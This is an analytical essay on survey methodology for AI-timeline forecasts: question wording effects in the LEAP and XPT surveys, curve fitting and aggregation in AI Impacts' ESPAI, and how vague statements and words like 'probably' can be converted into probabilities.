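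3. What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked the third question, described the second in a footnote, and presented the answer in the main text as if it were a response to the first.

Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't, because people judge the same events differently. On average, she expects the share to be 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. That is her best answer because the institute scores these predictions by squared error. If it scored them by the size of the miss without squaring it, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. Reading the 35% as her probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by about half.

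The same arithmetic also converts an answer back into a probability. If a panelist with the same opinion of her colleagues had answered 23%, she would have to think rapid progress only about 5% likely, since 0.05 × 85% + 0.95 × 20% is roughly 23%. Her answer would equal her probability if she expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, because the share would then be either 100% or 0%. But nobody can work out a panelist's probability from her answer without knowing what she thinks of the panel.

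We also can't assume that panelists did this calculation. The question, including the scenarios, was three and a half pages long and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it. As titotal points out, if the report itself mixed up the three questions, many respondents probably did too. The 23% is therefore probably an average of answers to different questions, and no formula can convert it into the experts' chance of rapid progress.

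The institute corrected the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the question, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score, while a forecast of the vote can be checked by counting. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a stubborn panelist who will call any outcome rapid can still usefully predict what the others will say. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but they don't justify leaving out the direct question. titotal suggests asking for the panelist's own probability first, then adding a question about the panel that the institute can score. The mistake affected one question out of 18, and Karger said it did not greatly affect the report's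 findings.

By spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was using better wording for its AGI question. It asked panelists for the probability that more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which is like the second question on titotal's list. The answers are at least probabilities, but they still depend partly on how panelists expect their colleagues to vote, so the 80% that experts gave for this century isn't purely a forecast about AI.

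Rewording the results didn't settle Bouchard's other complaint, that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose. Even in that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. This could produce an anchoring effect, in which the numbers or examples in a question pull answers toward themselves. Panelists might assume that the slow scenario was the least a sensible person could expect. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Even if both points are true, the anchor may still have had an effect. Researchers could measure it by giving some panelists a version in which the slowest scenario assumes less progress.

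More careful definitions reduce misunderstanding but don't eliminate it. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and other experts to define a threefold acceleration for a pilot survey on faster AI progress, but some participants' written reasons suggested that they had still understood it differently. Without those written reasons, the misreadings would have gone unnoticed. AI Impacts tries to catch such problems earlier by having test respondents explain aloud what they think each question means.

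### One in fifteen million

The most extreme wording effect on record is in estimates of extinction risk. It comes from a follow-up to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 project in which experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. The organizers asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

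The organizers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. It also doesn't show which answer is better. People may write 5% because it feels like a small number, without noticing that it means one chance in twenty. But a list of freak accidents may lead them to put extinction in the same category, and whether it belongs there is in dispute.

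Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, doubts that the effect undermines her survey's median of 5%. As far as she knows, researchers have observed it only once. Someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them had meant something minuscule. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human AI had more time to notice if 5% was too high, but their answers were similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who hadn't. This last argument is the weakest, because people who find the risk plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it.

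The 750,000-fold difference matters less for questions about dates than its size suggests. The ratio is that large only because one group of graduates gave an estimate of 5% and the other gave one close to zero, a difference of just five percentage points. The two ESPAI formats differed by twenty points on the chance that HLMI would arrive within 20 years. Among respondents who filled in probabilities, the median chance of HLMI rises by about one point a year between 20 and 40 years out, so lowering it by five points would delay the median date by around five years.

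The early end of a forecast is more sensitive to wording. A 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 might shrink a great deal if respondents had to write it as 1-in-X odds next to the chance of being struck by lightning. A government preparing for the possibility that AI arrives very soon depends on these early probabilities. The median answer of 0% for FAOL within ten years is also imprecise, because it could mean one in 300 or one in a billion. No one seems to have tried the 1-in-X format on AI researchers' dates, so how they would respond is guesswork.

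### Do experts have a belief to report?

These effects may arise because each expert has a fairly definite belief, which every question distorts a little in one direction or another. If so, better questions would bring us closer to that belief, and mixing questions with opposite biases would cancel some of the error. Or perhaps most experts have no particular date in mind until someone asks, and they make one up from whatever the question brings to mind. In that case, there is no existing belief for better wording to uncover. Adamczewski raises this possibility in a footnote, where he says purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree.

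The effects are regular, which fits the first reading. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who filled in probabilities gave later dates than those who filled in years, and a bias that constant can be measured and allowed for. The LEAP panelists also gave much the same answers about AI's effect on society when the institute repeated a question after nine months. But neither finding rules out the second reading, because people who improvise an answer may well improvise a similar one when they are asked again.

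The wording effects are harder to reconcile with a definite belief about timing because they are so large. A researcher who was confident that machines would outdo people at everything by about 2050 would surely notice that the question about occupations was nearly the same question. Few respondents had thought hard about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and most had no reason to have worked out a probability distribution. It therefore seems likely that a typical respondent has some loose opinions, for example that AI is advancing quickly and that certain jobs are very hard to automate, and that the wording determines which of them carries the most weight. These opinions can be sincere and well informed even if the respondent largely improvises the year.

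ESPAI can't settle this as it stands, because each respondent gets only one of the two answer formats. Nobody has contradicted themselves, since different people gave the 20-year and 40-year answers. A better test would give each person both formats, point out any conflict and ask for a revision. If people have an underlying belief, they should settle on the same curve whichever format came first. An easier check is to use the anonymized data that Grace and colleagues have published to see whether the gap between formats is smaller among the 7.6% who had thought extensively about timing. If it is, then thinking about the question produces a steadier belief, and those respondents' dates deserve more weight.

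Asking a question in several ways is useful whether or not experts already have a belief about the answer. If they do and the wording distorts it, the spread between versions gives a rough idea of how large the distortion is. If they don't, the spread is a reason not to take any single year they give seriously. AI Impacts found in its early survey rounds that answers were sensitive to framing. It has kept all the versions since, which also lets it compare answers to the same question across rounds.

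Asking a question in several versions can also show where wording makes little difference. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction-level outcomes in four ways, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is much better evidence of what researchers would say than the answer to a single question. However, all four versions asked for percentages, so they don't show whether asking for odds would change the answer.

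Extra versions of a question take up respondents' time and leave fewer answers to each, but the more serious objection is that when a survey has two headline dates, people can quote whichever they like. Of the 20 articles Adamczewski looked at that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Most readers of this literature have therefore seen the 2047 date for HLMI without learning that a nearly identical question about FAOL produced 2116.

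Adamczewski proposes combining the two questions into one headline forecast while keeping the separate results available. This would make selective quotation harder, and AI Impacts already does something similar when it merges the two answer formats. However, the combined date depends on which wordings the survey includes and how much weight each one gets. Adamczewski weights tasks and occupations equally, which is reasonable but not the only defensible choice. If AI Impacts added a third wording, the combined date could move by a decade even if no researcher changed their mind.

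## How are many answers turned into one forecast?

AI Impacts calculated its 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaging the curves. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data and found that the type of curve makes almost no difference to the result. The method of combining the curves matters more, and so does the decision to keep HLMI separate from full automation of labor (FAOL). His preferred choices give a 50% chance of automating all human work by 2073.

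### From three answers to a curve

The answers need some cleaning first. Some respondents typed a calendar year when they should have given a number of years, so Grace and colleagues converted these answers, changing 2033 to 10, for example. They also deleted sets of answers in which the probability fell as time passed, a mistake that 196 people made, and replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years. Small changes to the cleaning and the code between surveys moved the 2022 survey's date for HLMI only from 2059 to 2060.

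AI Impacts needs a full curve for each respondent to merge the answers given as years with those given as probabilities. The probability questions also cover different periods, 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI but 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL, because of a mistake in an earlier round that AI Impacts kept for consistency. The periods start when the survey does, so "in 20 years" meant 2042 to respondents in 2022 and 2043 to those in 2023. It would be simpler to report only the typical answer to each question, as the Forecasting Research Institute does when it gives the median expert's date.

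Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a common choice for waiting times, in which the probability density at t years is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. Stretching multiplies the time until every date by the same number, so the ratios between those times depend only on k. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years and 50% within 20. The 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date, which is possible only if k is about 1.5. With that k, the 90% date is about 2.6 times as far away as the 50% date, so the curve must reach 90% after a little over 52 years.

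A gamma curve fits many people's answers well. The median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, which a gamma curve matches almost exactly. But if a respondent gave the same first two answers and put 90% at 150 years, no gamma curve would pass through all three points.

### Choosing the least bad fit

When an exact fit is impossible, the analyst needs a loss function, which is a formula that scores how badly a curve misses. Write p for a probability that the respondent stated and q for the curve's probability at the same date. Adamczewski reports that all earlier analyses of the survey chose the curve with the smallest squared error, summed over the three points:

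Σ (p − q)²

The fit is often poor at the ends of the curve. No curve can go above 100%, so overshooting a 90% answer adds at most (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, to the total squared error. Turning someone's 50% into 60% adds just as much. The curve with the lowest total therefore often matches two points closely but misses the 10% or 90% point by a wide margin. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, which left a 10% chance that it would take longer or never happen. The fitted curve reduced that 10% to 0.02%.

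Adamczewski argues for the log loss instead:

−Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The log loss is smallest when q equals p, and it rises without limit as q approaches certainty about something the respondent doubted. The excess over this minimum is more than 25 times as large when p is 90% and q is 99.98% as when p is 50% and q is 60%. The squared error is almost the same in both cases.

The limit on squared error also affects answers of "never". Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 100, and says the probability will never reach 90%. A gamma curve can match the first two answers and reach 90% in under 300 years, and the penalty for contradicting the third is only 0.01. This may be why Grace and colleagues found that it made no difference which huge number they used for "never". A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent lasting doubt.

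Adamczewski tried to fix these problems with the log loss, several other standard curves and a "flexible" family that passes exactly through every point, but none of these changes had a dramatic effect on the combined forecast. He doesn't fully understand why, though he notes that most of the gamma fits were acceptable to begin with. He developed the flexible curves himself and they are proprietary, but he published the fitted versions so that others can check his results.

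Averaging probably accounts for much of it. He judges that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. Even if 15% of the curves were all ten percentage points too high in the same year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high. On the published HLMI curve, 1.5 points corresponds to a shift of about one year in the part before 2047 and about three years in the flatter part after it.

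The late dates for FAOL are more worrying. Respondents who filled in probabilities gave it an average chance of 25% within 50 years, the longest period they were asked about. The published 50% date of 2116 is 43 years beyond the end of that period. For these respondents, who make up half of the sample, the forecast for 2116 therefore depends on how a formula extends the curve. Different formulas gave similar results, which is reassuring, but they could all be wrong in the same direction.

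### Combining the curves

Once everyone has a curve, an analyst can combine their probabilities for each year. AI Impacts takes the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. This gives the chance of arrival by a given year if a randomly chosen respondent's curve were correct. Adamczewski takes the median, the middle probability when all of them are ranked. Both methods count each respondent equally, whatever their record as a forecaster.

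A prominent recommendation is to use the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasters, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. Their product is 1/891, and its square root is about 1/30. Odds of 1/30 correspond to a probability of about 3.2%.

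| Two forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The lower forecast drops from 1% in the first row to 0.1% in the second. This hardly changes the arithmetic mean, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds to about a third. That sensitivity is useful if the person who said 0.1% has good evidence that the event is far less likely than 1%, which the arithmetic mean would barely reflect. But if they typed a small number without much thought, the geometric mean of odds lets one careless answer greatly lower the combined forecast.

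In ESPAI the method fails because many people answered 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% means odds of zero, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so a single respondent who rules out HLMI by 2050 would make the combined probability zero even if the other 1,713 were nearly sure of it. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so it would make the combined probability 100%, and if both answers occur the result is undefined. When the survey asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years, at least half of the respondents said 0%. Even people who avoided those answers often have fitted curves so close to 0 or 1 in a given year that a computer can't tell the difference.

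One way around this is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, a technique called winsorizing. An analyst might raise answers below 1% to 1% and lower answers above 99% to 99%. But the choice of limit largely determines the result. If two people answer 0% and 10%, a floor of 1% gives a combined forecast of 3.2% (the first row of the table), while a floor of 0.1% gives 1.0% (the second row). Adamczewski thinks this makes the method too subjective for a headline figure.

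He found that the published average, which is the arithmetic mean of the ESPAI curves, roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%. In effect, the published method treats answers below 10% as 10% and answers above 90% as 90%. He finds this extreme, since the survey asked people for the dates at which they would be 10% and 90% sure. But few respondents had thought hard about timing, so there is some reason to distrust their most confident answers. Nobody has a record of these respondents' long-range forecasts that would show how much to distrust those answers.

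### Why not average the dates?

Averaging the years that people gave for a fixed probability, such as 50%, lets a few very long answers dominate the result, because a wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit. If 999 people say 20 years and one says "never", which AI Impacts enters as 100,000,000 years, the average wait is about 100,000 years. In the real data, the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years among people who filled in years, although the median was 20. For FAOL, the mean was 784,000 years and the median was 70.

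The median avoids this problem, because the middle answer is the same whether the longest answer is 500 years or forever. It also gives the same curve whether it is taken over people's probabilities for a given year or their dates for a given probability. Anyone whose probability for 2060 is above 50% must have a 50% date before 2060, so the same person is in the middle either way. Adamczewski chose the median only for this convenience, and says he is quite uncertain which method is best.

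The mean and the median differ most when opinion is lopsided. If three researchers give FAOL probabilities of 2%, 5% and 80% by 2050, the mean is 29% and the median is 5%. If the same three give 20%, 97% and 100% by 2150, the mean is 72% and the median is 97%. The median curve starts lower, climbs faster and ends higher than the mean curve, which makes the forecast look more certain. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations in the survey.

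For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, neither the mean nor the median summarizes the answers well. Many respondents give probabilities near zero and many others give probabilities near one. A mean of around 50% would describe almost nobody, and the median depends on which group is slightly larger. Reporting that the field is split would be more informative.

### What the reanalysis changed

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
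|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, reanalysis | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski lists 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the survey paper.)

The year 2843 results from averaging respondents' curves. By 2500, most of the curves put FAOL close to certain, but a sizable minority remain low. The mean can't reach 80% until enough of the low curves rise.

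Pooling the two questions accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski kept HLMI and FAOL separate, his methods gave 50% dates very similar to the published ones, so the median and the flexible curves can't have shifted the middle of the forecast much, though they did change its width. Because the FAOL answers are so late, pooling alone should have pushed the 80% date later, but the pooled date was seven years earlier than the date for HLMI alone, which must be mainly due to the median.

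His confidence varies a good deal from one choice to another:

| Choice | Effect | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the range of individual forecasts | Large for readers' understanding, none on the dates | Very high |
| Pooling HLMI and FAOL | Large | Moderate |
| Median instead of mean | Large | Very low |
| Flexible curves instead of gamma | Minimal | High |

The changes that move the dates are open to dispute and aren't the ones he is surest about, so 2073 is better read as an alternative to 2047 than as a correction of it. A competent analyst could fairly report the same answers as "50% by 2047" or "20% by 2048", depending on the method.

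Adamczewski would rather not publish a single year. If there is room for only one sentence, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. This is harder to misread than a median date. It still simplifies, because both years come from curves fitted to respondents' answers, and no respondent answered a question about either year.

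### A precise average of scattered opinions

The published graphs surround the average curve with a narrow 95% confidence band. The band estimates how much the average might have changed if different researchers from the same field had replied, though it is easy to mistake for the range of expert opinion. AI Impacts produces it by bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random sample from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average each time. The band covers the middle 95% of those averages.

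The band is so narrow because there are so many respondents, as a rough calculation shows. If individual probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 30 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 1,714 respondents, that is about 0.7 points, so the 95% band extends about 1.4 points either way. Surveying four times as many people would halve the band's width, even if they disagreed just as much.

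Adamczewski shows how much respondents disagree by shading the area between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their individual curves. Within this middle half, the chance of automation ranges from 1% to 60% by 2048 and from 25% to 100% by 2103. He chose the middle half because a band containing 95% of the forecasts would cover almost the whole graph.

Some of that range comes from pooling answers to differently worded questions. But people who answered the same question disagreed widely too. Among those who gave a probability for HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. Researchers may not realize how far apart they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much their views on HLMI's timing differed from those of a typical colleague in the field. Only 10% chose "a lot", while 44% chose "not much".

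An average curve doesn't show whether experts disagree with each other or are each unsure. Suppose half of a group is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2035 and the other half is certain that it will arrive in 2095. Their average probability of HLMI by 2050 is 50%. A group in which everyone is evenly split between the same two dates has exactly the same average curve. Everyone in the second group agrees that the date is unknown, but half of the experts in the first group are sure of something false, and a policymaker would benefit from finding out why they disagree.

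The answers are so scattered that most individual forecasts must be far from correct. Grace and colleagues accept this, but point out that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That holds if people's errors are largely independent and cancel out, but not if the same headlines or question wording pushed everyone in one direction. The bootstrap band does not measure this shared error.

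### Should HLMI and FAOL share one date?

Adamczewski pools the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions before taking the median. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

He regards HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, much like the year and probability formats that AI Impacts already merges. Grace and colleagues say they weight those formats equally because they don't know which is more accurate. They don't know whether HLMI or FAOL gives the better answer either. Anyone who rejects pooling on principle ought to publish four curves, one for each combination of question and format.

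Pooling would also discourage selective reporting like that of Sarma and colleagues, who lead with 2047 and mention full automation only among the limitations of surveys. For a reader who has no idea which question produced the better forecast, the pooled date of 2073 is a reasonable hedge. It is at most 37 years off either way, whereas 2047 is 63 years off if 2110 was the better answer.

The case against pooling is that the two questions may not describe the same event. HLMI and FAOL have different definitions, unlike the year and probability formats, which share one. Based on their experience testing the questions, Grace and colleagues think that some respondents may picture physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. If so, 2073 combines a date for mental work with a date for all work, and no respondent was forecasting that combination. Only the HLMI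 answers assume that science continues without major disruption, which also makes it hard to say what the combined probability refers to.

Pooling also hides the early part of the HLMI forecast. The published HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, seventeen years before the pooled one. A government that wants to be ready once the chance reaches 20% would plan very differently depending on which curve it used.

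The pooled range of 2048 to 2103 is a better headline than 2047 alone, which leaves out half of what the survey found. For a particular decision, the separate curves are more useful. A labor ministry concerned with whole jobs, including physical ones, should start from the FAOL curve, and can treat the gap between it and the HLMI curve as a warning that either date reflects researchers' beliefs only loosely.

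## How can a vague statement be turned into a probability?

Surveys give analysts numbers, but most experts only ever offer a sentence. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* collects several such statements made after AI "reasoning models" arrived. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Readers who use such remarks as forecasts have to fill in missing details, and the more they fill in, the more the forecast reflects their own judgment instead of the expert's.

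### The parts of a scorable forecast

A forecast is scorable if people who disagree about AI would still agree, once the deadline has passed, on whether it came true. That takes five things:

- an event, such as AI doing the work of software engineers
- a threshold that settles borderline cases (which tasks, how reliably, at what cost, and who judges)
- a date by which the event must happen
- a probability
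- any conditions, such as governments not halting AI training

*Pacing the Frontier*, an employee statement signed in July 2026, says the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It gives no threshold for what counts as automating AI research, and the probability depends heavily on which threshold is chosen. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that AI systems for automating AI research are ones that "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They borrowed the term from a forecaster who used it for systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company, which is a far higher threshold.

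Under the first definition, the event has arguably already happened. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic index on which the company's model Claude led 26% of the measured research work on models in August, up from under 1% in February. Under the second definition, the event had not happened in August, because people still set the tasks and supervised the work.

The statement doesn't specify how soon "close" is or how likely "could" is. It also describes what the companies believe, so someone could honestly sign it while expecting automation to take twenty years. A scorable version might give a 40% chance that, by the end of 2028, at least one leading company could dismiss all its human researchers without slowing down, provided that no government restricts training. But another reader could change the probability to 70% and the year to 2027, and claim to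 be just as faithful to the original.

Benaich, an investor who reviews the field every year, makes a more specific prediction. He expects that within 12 months an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power. He gives an event, a deadline and part of a threshold, but doesn't specify which human team the AI must beat or who decides the winner. The deadline is also unclear, because he calls his 12-month predictions "2027 forecasts". He published them before the November 2026 elections, so a success in December 2027 would fall within that year but outside the 12 months.

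He gives no probability either, so readers can't tell whether he is nearly certain or thinks the outcome is slightly more likely than not. When he graded the previous year's predictions, he recorded two hits, three misses and five partial results. Some partial results are unavoidable, but half is a lot, and tighter thresholds would probably have turned some of them into hits or misses.

Skeptics can be just as vague. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticizing "the vast investments in scaling", meaning the effort to improve AI by adding computing power and data. His skepticism is clear, but he makes no prediction that readers could check. His criticism of scaling might be right even if a new method produced AGI in 2029.

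### What people mean by "probably"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds this meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. The other board members had all agreed on the sentence, but when Kent asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

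Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to prevent this. It put "almost certain" at 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" at 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" at 30%, give or take 10. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban phrases such as "serious possibility".

The chart recorded how Kent thought people should use the words. To find out how they did use them, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. For each of 41 expressions, they chose a probability from 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, or marked it as impossible to quantify. The analysts agreed well on some expressions and badly on others:

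| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

"Probably" can therefore be converted into a probability fairly safely, but "could", the word in the employees' statement, cannot. Policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than analysts did, which suggests that the people who must act on a warning read it as weaker than its writers intended. Wark also asked about "next few years", a phrase AI forecasters often use. About a third of respondents took it to mean two to five years, slightly fewer chose two to four, and a fifth chose two to three.

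These were professionals who wrote or read such language for a living. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes for everyone and assigns an official range to each of its probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms as intended. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on a 2007 IPCC report and asked what probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the official table of terms. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each term, with one group shown the official range and the other a narrower one.

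| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, words only | Median reading, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to 50% than intended, and without numbers they hardly distinguished "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Some of the sentences contained double negatives, which probably made them harder to interpret, although Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Answers also varied widely around the medians, and a quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%.

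Access to the official table helped only slightly. Putting a range in the sentence worked better, but even then 41% of the best estimates fell outside the official range, compared with 53% when the sentence gave no range. A later study by Budescu's team collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages and found the same pull toward 50% everywhere. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of readers in that study understood the terms as the IPCC intended, rising to 40% when they also saw the numbers. Budescu told them that people may have let their own opinion of an event's likelihood affect their reading. The same could easily happen with AI, where someone who finds AGI absurd may hear "probably within ten years" as a weaker claim than an enthusiast does.

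Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, recommend that an organization instead define its terms to match ordinary usage. They set the boundaries between terms from the answers of American respondents, then checked them against how Australian and British readers had understood the IPCC sentences. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that only 26% of those readings fitted the official scale and about 40% fitted the new one, which still left out most readings.

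Vague statements are easier to interpret when a forecaster follows one expert. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several literature reviews suggest each person uses words like "likely" fairly consistently, and that most of the variation is between people, though other studies dispute this. If an expert once explains that "likely" means about 75%, that is a better guide to their other statements than any general table of probability words.

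### From a sentence to a median date

Suppose an expert says that AGI will "probably" arrive within ten years. Kent's range for "probable" was 63% to 87%, and the main range in Wark's survey was 60% to 80%, with a fair number of answers outside it. A reader might therefore take "probably" to mean 55% to 85%. This gives an approximate value for one point on the cumulative distribution of arrival dates. To get a median date, the reader has to assume how the probability is spread over the years.

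The simplest assumption is a constant yearly chance. Each year in which AGI hasn't yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving. If p is the probability of arrival within ten years, the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after t years is

(1 − p)^(t/10)

The median date is when this equals one half:

t = 10 × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If "probably" means 55%, the median is 10 × 0.693/0.799, or about 8.7 years away. If it means 85%, the median is 10 × 0.693/1.897, or about 3.7 years away, which is five years sooner. The yearly chance is about 8% in the first case and 17% in the second.

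The yearly chance of AGI need not be constant. An expert who thinks several hard problems remain would expect little chance next year and a growing chance later. One who thinks today's methods will either succeed soon or stall would expect the chance to start higher and then fall. Replacing t/10 in the formula with (t/10)^k covers both cases. If k is 1, the yearly chance is constant. If k is 2, it starts near zero and rises steadily, and if k is ½, it starts high and falls. All three curves give the same probability at ten years, so all three fit what the expert said.

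| Yearly chance | Median if "probably" is 55% | If it is 70% | If it is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (k = 2) | 9.3 years | 7.6 years | 6.0 years |
| Constant (k = 1) | 8.7 years | 5.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Falling (k = ½) | 7.5 years | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |

In the 55% column, the assumed curve matters little because the median is close to the ten years the expert mentioned. In the 85% column, the median is much earlier and depends mostly on the curve. The early part of the forecast is even more sensitive to it. If "probably" means 70%, the chance of AGI reaches 10% after about ten months with a constant yearly chance, but only after about three years with a rising one. Recording the remark as "55% to 85% by ten years from now" is therefore safer than converting it to a median, unless the expert also explains what they expect in the meantime.

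None of this accounts for uncertainty about what the expert meant by AGI. Suppose the expert meant only office work, but the reader wants a date for machines that can also do physical work. If the reader thinks robots would take another five years, the constant-chance range of 3.7 to 8.7 years becomes 8.7 to 13.7 years.

### A majority verdict without a date

Skeptics of short timelines often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional societies. Teun van der Weij reported on the forum LessWrong that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The survey had 475 respondents. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% worked in academia and 53% in North America.

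The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they could choose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI reports that 31% chose the questions on AI with physical bodies, and 36% chose those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share chose the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 110 to 130 people. AGI may well have been more popular, but the people who answered those questions still chose the topic themselves.

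This answer couldn't be turned into a date even if the sample were perfect, because the question was about whether a method would work. Imagine two researchers who each give scaling a 5% chance of reaching AGI. One expects somebody to find the missing idea within five years, and the other doesn't expect it this century. Both would choose "very unlikely", although their dates for AGI are many decades apart. The probability of AGI by a given year is the chance that scaling alone has reached it by then, plus the chance that scaling hasn't but something else has. The survey result bears only on the first of these chances, and it doesn't specify a year.

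"Current approaches" also lacks a fixed meaning. Benaich describes an experiment in which changing an AI model's tools, context and feedback raised its success rate on a set of coding tasks from 52.5% to 65.5% without any retraining. Researchers might disagree about whether that is part of the current approach or a new idea. If AGI comes from a long series of such changes, the 76% could be judged right or wrong depending on how those changes are classified.

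The answers are also less pessimistic than they sound. Readers of the IPCC sentences took "unlikely" to mean about 33%. If the 76% had an average of 25% in mind, and everyone else an average of 60%, the average chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI would be 0.76 × 25% + 0.24 × 60%, or about 33%. As with LEAP's question about scenarios, the 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability.

The result is more useful as a check on other forecasts. Someone who gets an early AGI date only by extrapolating growth in computing power is assuming something most of these respondents doubted, and should explain why.

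### Asking for more than a sentence

The most direct way to clarify a vague statement is to ask the speaker what they meant. Field and colleagues did this in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven of the 25 came from a literature search, eight from conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. The interviewers defined the main terms, asked 14 core questions and followed up to find out how confident people were. After a prediction, they often asked what evidence would change the person's mind.

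Of the 25 people, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many expected that having good ideas would be harder for AI.

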